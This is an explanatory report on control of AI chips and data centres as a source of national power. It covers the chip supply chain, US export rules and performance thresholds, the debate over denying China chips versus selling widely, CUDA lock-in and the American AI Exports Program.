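# Control of AI chips and data centres as a source of national power

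## How AI chips are made, sold and controlled

AI chips are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to the public takes even more. The number of chips a country can get therefore limits what its companies, universities and armed forces can do with AI. People in the field call the computing power available for AI "compute", whether the user owns the chips or rents time on them.

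No country makes these chips alone. Typically an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese company manufactures it on Dutch machines, and a South Korean company supplies the memory. Since October 2022 the United States has used its place in this chain to keep the most capable chips out of China. Other governments have had to respond, and people disagree about whether a country should deny chips to its rivals, sell them widely, host them on its own territory or do without foreign ones.

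### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips such as the H100 but owns no factories to make them, and the same is true of AMD, its closest American competitor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's data-centre processors as by far the most widely used for AI work. It compares the best chips of Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and finds AMD and Intel catching up on performance, though not by enough to change the market much. Part of the reason is CUDA, the Nvidia software framework for which developers have been writing programs since the 2000s. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, mostly for their own data centres, and Nvidia's exact share depends on whether one counts those. The split hardly matters for national power, because all of these designers are American and a buyer who switches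 from Nvidia to AMD or Google still has to deal with the US government.

A factory turns the design into silicon by using lithography machines to project it onto a wafer with light, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence. A lithography machine's optics can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that as Nvidia's chips approached that limit, the company began joining several pieces of silicon into one processor, starting with its 2024 generation.

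The US government also has some control over foreign chip-making machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to foreign machines that depend on US technology, or that contain chips nobody could have produced without it. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls.

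A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the H100, took 70.4 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 7.1 per cent and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.2 per cent. These shares cover all types of chips. TrendForce (2025) attributed TSMC's growth in the previous quarter to both Apple's stockpiling for new iPhones and Nvidia's orders. Dependence on TSMC is probably greater for AI chips alone, since it makes the leading models for Nvidia, AMD and Google.

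Demand continued to exceed capacity in 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries rose 11.5 per cent from the first quarter to the second, partly because advanced processes for AI chips were in short supply. Taiwan's government can stop a TSMC shipment under its own export law. The United States can also stop one under a rule that applies American law to goods that foreign factories make with American tools.

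A processor this fast sits idle unless data reach it quickly, so each H100 has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory have taken 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. For many uses, memory now limits performance more than computing speed does. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The South Korean government can stop exports by the two Korean firms, and since December 2024 American controls have applied to sales by all three.

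TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts processor and memory side by side on a common base. Outside specialists package and test many other kinds of chip, and Taiwanese and Chinese companies together hold more than 70 per cent of that business, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Much of this work is routine, so the figure is not evidence of Chinese control over AI chips.

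Finished chips go into servers, usually eight to a machine. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Gigabyte, and some through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, all American, and they rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to a great many resellers, most of them small and scattered across the world.

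American law still applies to a chip once a reseller has it, but it is harder to enforce. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a reseller's actions unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. An exporter must inquire if a transaction looks suspicious, and deliberately avoiding finding out does not protect it. The reseller is also liable, wherever it is. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company by itself, but a criminal case requires another government's help to arrest and extradite the defendant.

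The final stage is the data centre, where the host country's government controls the land, electricity and building permits and can send inspectors. The United States can attach conditions to the export licence. Both governments therefore have a say over the chips once they are running, and they may want different things.

### Why a narrow chain gives power

The standard account of how such a chain becomes an instrument of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that connections in global networks concentrate in a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it. The state can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after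 a prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. Their argument challenged an older view that trade restrains all countries by making them depend on each other. Their leading example was SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The US Treasury drew on SWIFT's records after September 2001 to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

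Both effects are visible with chips. An example of the chokepoint effect came in October 2023, when BIS placed special restrictions on two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that a foundry then needed an American licence before it could send them chips. The two companies could still design processors, but the foundries best able to make them could not supply them without US approval.

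The panopticon effect comes from the information companies must submit to get export licences. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell certain AI chips to China has to report how many of them it has shipped to American customers, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list the remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who will have access to the chips over a network. BIS would struggle to collect such a list any other way. But if a government refuses every application, companies soon stop applying, and buyers who have given up on licences turn to sellers the government cannot see.

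Farrell and Newman's argument applies to a hub only if it has few suppliers, is slow to replace, and falls under a state's legal authority. Few companies make lithography machines, run leading-edge foundries or produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but many resell chips, which is one reason to expect some buyers to get around controls through resale.

How quickly a chip designer can find a substitute for TSMC depends on where the designer is based. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest manufacturing generation, 2-nanometre, to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. An American designer therefore has alternatives in principle, but the report also describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, and a new plant takes years to build. A Chinese designer gains nothing from the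 competition, because Intel is American and Samsung's factories also use American tools.

China could escape the controls by building the whole chip supply chain at home. According to the 2024 BIS text, Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so the ambition predates the controls. Still, each use of a chokepoint gives the target another reason to find a way around it, so this kind of leverage tends to weaken with use. Much of the disagreement over American policy is about how fast it weakens, which is an empirical question.

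The United States has no factory that could replace TSMC's and no company that makes machines like ASML's. It has used export law to establish legal authority over the chip supply chain.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Export law first has to determine which chips are powerful enough to control. Since October 2023 the main American measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

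TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the arithmetic inside an AI model consists largely of these steps. Chip makers count each step as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. In practice, one can multiply the operations per second on a chip's data sheet by the number of bits in each number.

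The data sheet needs some care. For the version of the H100 that goes into large clusters (Nvidia labels it SXM), it advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut available when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The American measure counts only dense operations, without the shortcut, and the right figure is half of the advertised one:

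1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

The H100 performs half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so multiplying operations by bit length gives the same result for both. When the results differ, the highest one counts, so a maker cannot get a chip under a threshold by quoting its speed at the bit length that gives the lowest result.

TPP divided by 15,832 gives the number of H100-equivalents. The January 2026 rule on sales to China covers chips below a TPP of 21,000, or 1.33 H100-equivalents each. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of about 750.

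TPP measures only peak arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent even though it runs large models noticeably faster. BIS allowed for this in January 2026 by adding a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second to its TPP limit. Performance also depends on the links between chips and the quality of the software. H100-equivalents are therefore a sound way to compare raw capacity, but only a rough guide to what a user can get done.

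### The legal instruments

An **export licence** is government permission for one shipment, or a series of them, to a named recipient. An applicant's chances depend largely on which review policy BIS applies. BIS usually refuses applications under a presumption of denial, but weighs each one on its merits under case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved American exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

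A chip can still need an American licence after it leaves the United States. Sending it from Singapore to Malaysia is a **re-export**, and handing it to a new owner inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Either can require a separate licence. The January 2026 rule from BIS eased restrictions only on exports from the United States, so an application to send an H200 from a third country to China still faces a presumption of denial.

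The **restricted countries** are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries covered by the latest rule, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Officials consider where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, so a Chinese company's European subsidiary faces the same presumption of denial as a buyer in Russia. Licence requirements also cover some countries that might re-export chips. In October 2023 BIS extended them to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, among others, after seeing Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

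The **Entity List** names foreign companies to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, mostly Chinese companies but also some from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through an affiliate with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

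An **end-use control** restricts goods according to what the buyer will do with them. Under the October 2022 rules, even an ordinary item within American jurisdiction could need a licence if it was going to a Chinese supercomputer or to certain Chinese chip factories, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains. In November 2026 BIS applied this kind of control to data centres that rent computing power to companies from the restricted countries. Such controls generally depend on what the exporter knew, so a seller who asks few questions is hard to catch.

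The **foreign direct product rule** has the widest reach. A product with no American parts can fall under US law if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American. Advanced foundries depend on American tools and design software, so the rule can cover chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and SK hynix in South Korea. It does not cover everything they make, because each version of the rule applies only to particular combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses, according to the 2024 text from BIS. The version for AI chips has had worldwide scope since January 2025, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

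A foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for or who will end up with it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless that presumption is overcome. A later BIS notice (2026) sets out three ways to overcome it: through a designer that BIS has approved, through a packaging company that BIS has approved, or through a designer that meets set criteria. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options according to where the designer has its headquarters. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers in Israel can no longer qualify on the criteria and need approval from BIS. Washington's authority over a foundry in Taiwan thus gives it influence over chip companies in a friendly country,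 a much broader power than keeping American goods from an enemy.

### The main rules since 2022

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical machine that surpasses people at everything, but the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the November 2026 press release from BIS (2026) are therefore AI chips under a new name.

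| Date | Rule or announcement | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China; two new foreign direct product rules | BIS |
| October 2023 | Revised controls | New performance thresholds; licences for more countries, to stop diversion | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and machines | Licences for HBM; foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List | Mondaq |
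| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, in tiers of countries | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Foundries and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled | BIS |
| May 2025 | Announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS declares that it will not enforce the rule | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2026 | Revised licence policy for China | Case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips | BIS |
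| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Licences for chips in data centres that serve companies from restricted countries above a threshold; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

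## The case for denying China advanced chips

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the rationale for the controls in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before BIS published the first ones. He said that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. The old policy had allowed American companies to sell China chips that were a little out of date, but Sullivan's ruled out such sales if the chips were still good enough to help China catch up.

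Other supporters of denial include the House Select Committee on China, which Congress set up in 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and analysts such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Their emphasis differs, but the argument they share has five premises:

1. Compute limits how many strong AI models a country can train, and how much work it can get out of them.
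2. Strong models have military, intelligence and cyber uses, and chips sold to civilian buyers in China would serve those uses too.
3. China cannot yet make enough good chips to replace the ones it would otherwise buy.
4. The United States can enforce its controls well enough to keep most of those chips out of Chinese hands.
5. The resulting lead is worth more than it costs in lost sales and in the push it gives to China's own chip industry.

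Short statements of the case often include only the first three premises. The argument also depends on the other two, because a ban that buyers can easily evade, or that mainly speeds up Chinese manufacturers, would not preserve a lead for long.

### What the supporters argue

Amodei argued in an essay of January 2025 that chips still matter when training gets cheaper, because developers find cheaper ways to train models every year and spend the savings on training better ones. He was responding to many commentators who had concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Amodei's view was that a company with ten times as many chips can use DeepSeek's methods and still get further. He also argued that AI can help to build its successors, so even a temporary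 lead might become a lasting one. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in denying them advanced chips.

How long a lead in compute lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the compute of an American one and learns of every new method at once. At the slow end of that range, it would reach the American developer's present level in about two years. At the fast end, it would take less than seven months. Denying China chips therefore delays its developers, and the value of that delay depends on what the leader does in the meantime.

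Compute also matters after training. A country with a good model but few chips can run only a few copies of it, which seriously limits its ability to search millions of lines of software for weaknesses or sift through large numbers of intercepted messages.

The fullest official statement on military uses is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It says China uses advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also accuses China of using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added cyber attacks, automatic target recognition and missile guidance to the list. Both rules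 describe what the chips could do or what American officials believe, and they give little public evidence that particular weapons depended on particular chips.

Most Chinese buyers of AI chips are ordinary technology companies, but supporters of denial argue that the United States cannot refuse only the military buyers because it cannot tell which they are. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to remove barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, and BIS argued that this makes it harder to know which goods will end up in restricted uses. The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, similarly warned in July 2025 that China would use American chips to train models for its armed forces and for censorship.

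The official justification is still narrower than Sullivan's. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the controls "maintain our clear focus on military applications". A policy of keeping the largest possible lead in AI would restrict the same chips even if the Chinese army had no use for them. Chinese officials have noticed the difference, and it makes American assurances about the controls' limited purpose harder to believe.

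McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, focuses on China's shortage of chips and argues that the published plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, show it falling further behind Nvidia. If so, each American chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute rather than just replacing a Chinese chip. Some people doubted this from the start. BIS records that a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and intended to keep the controls as focused as its aims allowed.

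### The October 2022 rule and Nvidia's answer

The first rule had to turn "advanced chip" into numbers that an exporter could check. BIS required a licence for a chip going to China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Performance:** the chip scored 4,800 or more on a measure close to today's TPP.
- **Bandwidth:** the chip could exchange 600 gigabytes a second or more with other chips, leaving out ordinary working memory.

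The performance limit is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. That is about 0.3 H100-equivalents. BIS reviewed most export licence applications under a presumption of denial.

The bandwidth condition makes sense because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting, so even if it computes quickly, it is better suited to smaller jobs. Restricting only chips with both high speed and high bandwidth was a way to limit the supply of chips suited to large training clusters while sparing other fast processors.

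Nvidia could comply with the rule by slowing the links between its chips. Its A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance but links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, reducing the links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 in the Chinese version, the H800. Both Chinese versions were legal, and each had the same TPP as the chip it replaced, so an H800 counts as one full H100-equivalent.

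Good engineers were able to work around the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or 2,048 H100-equivalents. According to its technical report, the company set aside part of each processor to handle communication and arranged the work so that chips calculated while data were in transit. People who doubt the controls cite DeepSeek as proof that they failed. Supporters say the limits were badly set, since the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell the chips DeepSeek used.

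### The October 2023 rule

BIS had reached a similar conclusion before DeepSeek trained V3. It acknowledged in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the bandwidth condition and kept the figure of 4,800, now as a limit on TPP alone. After companies complained that there were several ways to calculate a chip's score, BIS also changed how bit length is measured. The 2022 rule used the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, while the 2023 rule counts only the numbers that the chip multiplies.

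Without a bandwidth limit, the obvious way around the rule was to make smaller chips, each under 4,800, and buy more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip's performance density is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by its die area, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip now falls into the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

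The H800 needed no licence under the 2022 rule but needs one under the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the 2022 limit, but its bandwidth was too low for that rule to apply. Its other connections add too little to the 400 gigabytes a second to reach the threshold of 600. Under the 2023 rule, its TPP is enough by itself. The chip also exceeds the density limit, because its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19.4 (15,832 ÷ 814).

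| Chip | TPP | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Performance density | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | 6.0 | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | 6.0 | Required |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Required | 19.4 | Required |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not required | 19.4 | Required |

If Nvidia cut the H800's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. To get the density below 5.92, Nvidia would have to spread each chip's performance over at least 669 square millimetres, more than three times the area. The buyer could still assemble a large cluster, but would pay for much more silicon. If Nvidia cut the design into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP just under the floor of 1,600. BIS was presumably willing to leave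 that gap because connecting ten chips is slow and expensive.

A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller could notify BIS before sending one of these to China, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below both sets of limits.

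Such limits leave a gap between the chips that Chinese companies can buy freely and the best ones available elsewhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the controls produced a 23.6-fold gap in performance, and that a recent rule change reduced it to 3.54-fold. Supporters of denial would say that change gave up most of the advantage. However, these figures compare single chips, and a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more money and electricity. The gap in a country's total compute may therefore be much smaller or larger than the gap between chips.

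BIS was also concerned about who was buying the chips. Its 2023 rule cites reports of Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres outside China. The rule based controls on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, and BIS asked cloud providers for advice on customer checks. The rule did not yet stop a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned, and the fourth premise, on enforcement, has always been the most vulnerable to such gaps.

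### Chip controls and agreements on AI

Some people support the controls mainly because they fear advanced AI itself. They want governments to be able to slow or stop its development if it becomes too dangerous, and chips are the easiest part of that development to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear goods. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

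In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls would make this easier, because fewer governments would have to take part if compute were in fewer countries. They also suggest that strong chip controls and very good security for the models might make a treaty unnecessary for a while. The American government could then regulate its own developers without worrying that a foreign rival would overtake them.

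Security matters in that scenario because stolen models undo much of the benefit. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a small cluster can run a model that took thousands of times as many chips to train. He therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, which requires knowing where the large clusters are. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres. Smuggled chips may have no paper trail, and he thinks it may be effectively impossible to bring chips back under supervision once they have spread widely.

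The counterargument is that the same controls sour the relations on which any agreement would depend. Such a treaty requires China to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings, at the request of a country that openly aims to stay as far ahead of it as possible. When American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions. The controls had not prevented the two sides from meeting, but the talks produced no agreement. Barnett, who is sympathetic to restraint, lists geopolitical change among the factors that could make states more likely to refuse verification.

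Denial could also weaken the concentration of production that makes chips easy to govern. Barnett warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread to more suppliers, and the controls push China to develop its own suppliers. Inspectors can now learn a great deal from TSMC's records, but those records would not cover chips made by SMIC.

Belfield instead proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. He considers access to chips a key incentive to join, and expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The scheme needs export controls, because no country would accept inspections in return for chips it could already buy freely. But the United States would also have to be willing to sell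 to China once China complied, which is incompatible with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

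## The case for selling American chips widely

People who want to sell American chips widely also want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree with supporters of denial about where its leverage comes from. Supporters of wide sales argue that a government can only cut off a country that depends on it, so they want as many countries as possible to build on American chips and software. They also expect customers whom the United States turns away to buy from China.

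The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who co-founded and runs Nvidia. He told investors in May 2025 that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". Democrats and Republicans have both criticised him for supporting looser rules on China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, just as Anthropic would profit from denying chips to China.

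David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar case inside the government. When the administration decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, Sacks said the move would "deprive Huawei" of a giant home market.

### Research money and rival suppliers

Chip designers spend billions of dollars on a new chip before they sell any, so a larger market lets them fund more research. Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year to January 2025, when customers in China brought in about $17 billion of its revenue. Its revenue still grew by about 65 per cent the following year, although it sold few AI chips in China after April 2025. As long as TSMC cannot make enough chips for everyone, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else and adds little to Nvidia's research budget. Sales to China would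 add more in a slump, when TSMC would have spare capacity.

Another argument for selling American chips widely is that it holds back rivals, whatever it does for Nvidia's finances. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia still needs chips, and if it buys them from Huawei, its money helps pay for Huawei's next design. Its engineers also find faults in Huawei's software and publish code that other Huawei customers can use. Huawei can then offer a better product in other countries.

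Supporters often point to 5G mobile networks. Huawei had already sold telecoms equipment around the world when the US government began urging other countries to remove it, and no American company made a full alternative. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants to act earlier with AI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack* quotes him as saying that when China can make complete chips of its own, American ones should be "already there and already around the world".

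This kind of leverage works slowly. Chips keep running after a government stops further sales, so it can mainly threaten to withhold the next generation, repairs and software updates. That threat is serious for a customer who would need years to switch suppliers, which is why much of the argument depends on software that makes switching slow.

### How CUDA keeps developers with Nvidia

A trained model is a file of numbers that can run on any suitable chip with enough memory. The software that does the calculations ties developers to Nvidia.

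Most AI developers write in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, in which one line of code can multiply two large tables of numbers. To do the multiplication, PyTorch runs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among a chip's thousands of arithmetic units and schedules when to fetch each number from memory. Nvidia's CUDA includes libraries of fast kernels for common operations, and the company also supplies software that passes results between chips. For new operations, CUDA provides a language for writing kernels and tools for finding out why they are slow.

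Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money selling chips. Researchers test their code on Nvidia chips before publishing it, so new methods usually work there first, which gives other researchers a reason to buy them too.

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is called CANN. A developer who wants to move a model's code to it has to do roughly the following:

1. Install Huawei's adapter for PyTorch and redirect the program to Huawei's chips. For a standard model, this may take only a few changes.
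2. Find the operations for which Huawei has no kernel, or only a slow one, and write new ones. Huawei's chips arrange their arithmetic units and memory differently, so a line-by-line translation of Nvidia's kernel would often run badly.
3. Replace the software that connects the chips, and work out again how to divide the model among them.
4. Check the results. Different chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and small errors can build up over weeks of training until the run fails.

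The main burdens of switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's are engineers' time and delay, and they can be heavy even for a very good team. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but had gone back to Nvidia's for the training. It was still working with Huawei on running the finished model. Huawei reported the same year that it had trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on its own chips, so a company can make the switch if it is willing to accept the extra work and delay.

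Large American developers can also do without CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. Lock-in is weaker still for people who only use finished models. A hospital that pays for an AI service never writes code for the chips and may not know who made them.

AI tools may make switching easier still. They are well suited to writing kernels because a working version usually exists already, so a computer can check each attempt against it and time the result. When *KernelBench*, a test by Stanford researchers, came out in early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. Models have become much better at programming since then. *MultiKernelBench*, also from 2025, covered Huawei's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and found that models did worse on chips with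 less code in their training data. This favours Nvidia for now, but the advantage will shrink as Huawei's customers publish more code. That is a reason to keep them on CUDA. But if AI tools are going to make switching easy anyway, a sale today creates less dependence than Huang assumes.

### The AI Action Plan and the American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, the White House adopted much of the argument for wide sales in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan, which Sacks co-wrote, calls for making American AI "the gold standard for AI worldwide". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts the plan's chapter on international policy, which promotes American technology abroad, with the Biden administration's heavy reliance on chip controls. The plan still keeps controls, and it suggests further bans on components of chip-making machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces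 AI Action Plan for the United States*.

On the same day Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which set up what became the American AI Exports Program. Its purpose is to sell AI as a "full-stack" package, in which a buyer gets everything from the chips to the finished application. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists five layers that each package must contain:

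- chips, servers and related infrastructure
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses, such as education or health care

A full package matters because buyers of American chips do not have to use American models. Many run Chinese models on Nvidia hardware, since companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download theirs. If only the chips were American, the US government would have some leverage over their supply but little influence over the models people use.

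Companies apply as a consortium under a lead company, the "anchor member". Foreign companies can join unless they are located in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or are under Chinese ownership or control. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Each applicant must also name a target market and the foreign competitors there.

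The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the department selected 33 consortia for the scheme, by then renamed the American SI Exports Program. Some companies lead more than one consortium, so there are 19 anchor members. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them.

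The packages differ a good deal. Salesforce offers AI agents on its own cloud platform, which uses US infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A customer could buy that service without importing any chips. Armada, another consortium leader, calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" (Armada, 2026), a term that usually means equipment under the customer's own control.

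American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies. The consortia also get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal finance. One possible lender is the Export-Import Bank, which started its ExportAI initiative in May 2026, according to Pillsbury. From 30 November, companies can also apply for support on a single foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal requires. This will make the programme easier to use, but it lets a consortium sell chips without American models.

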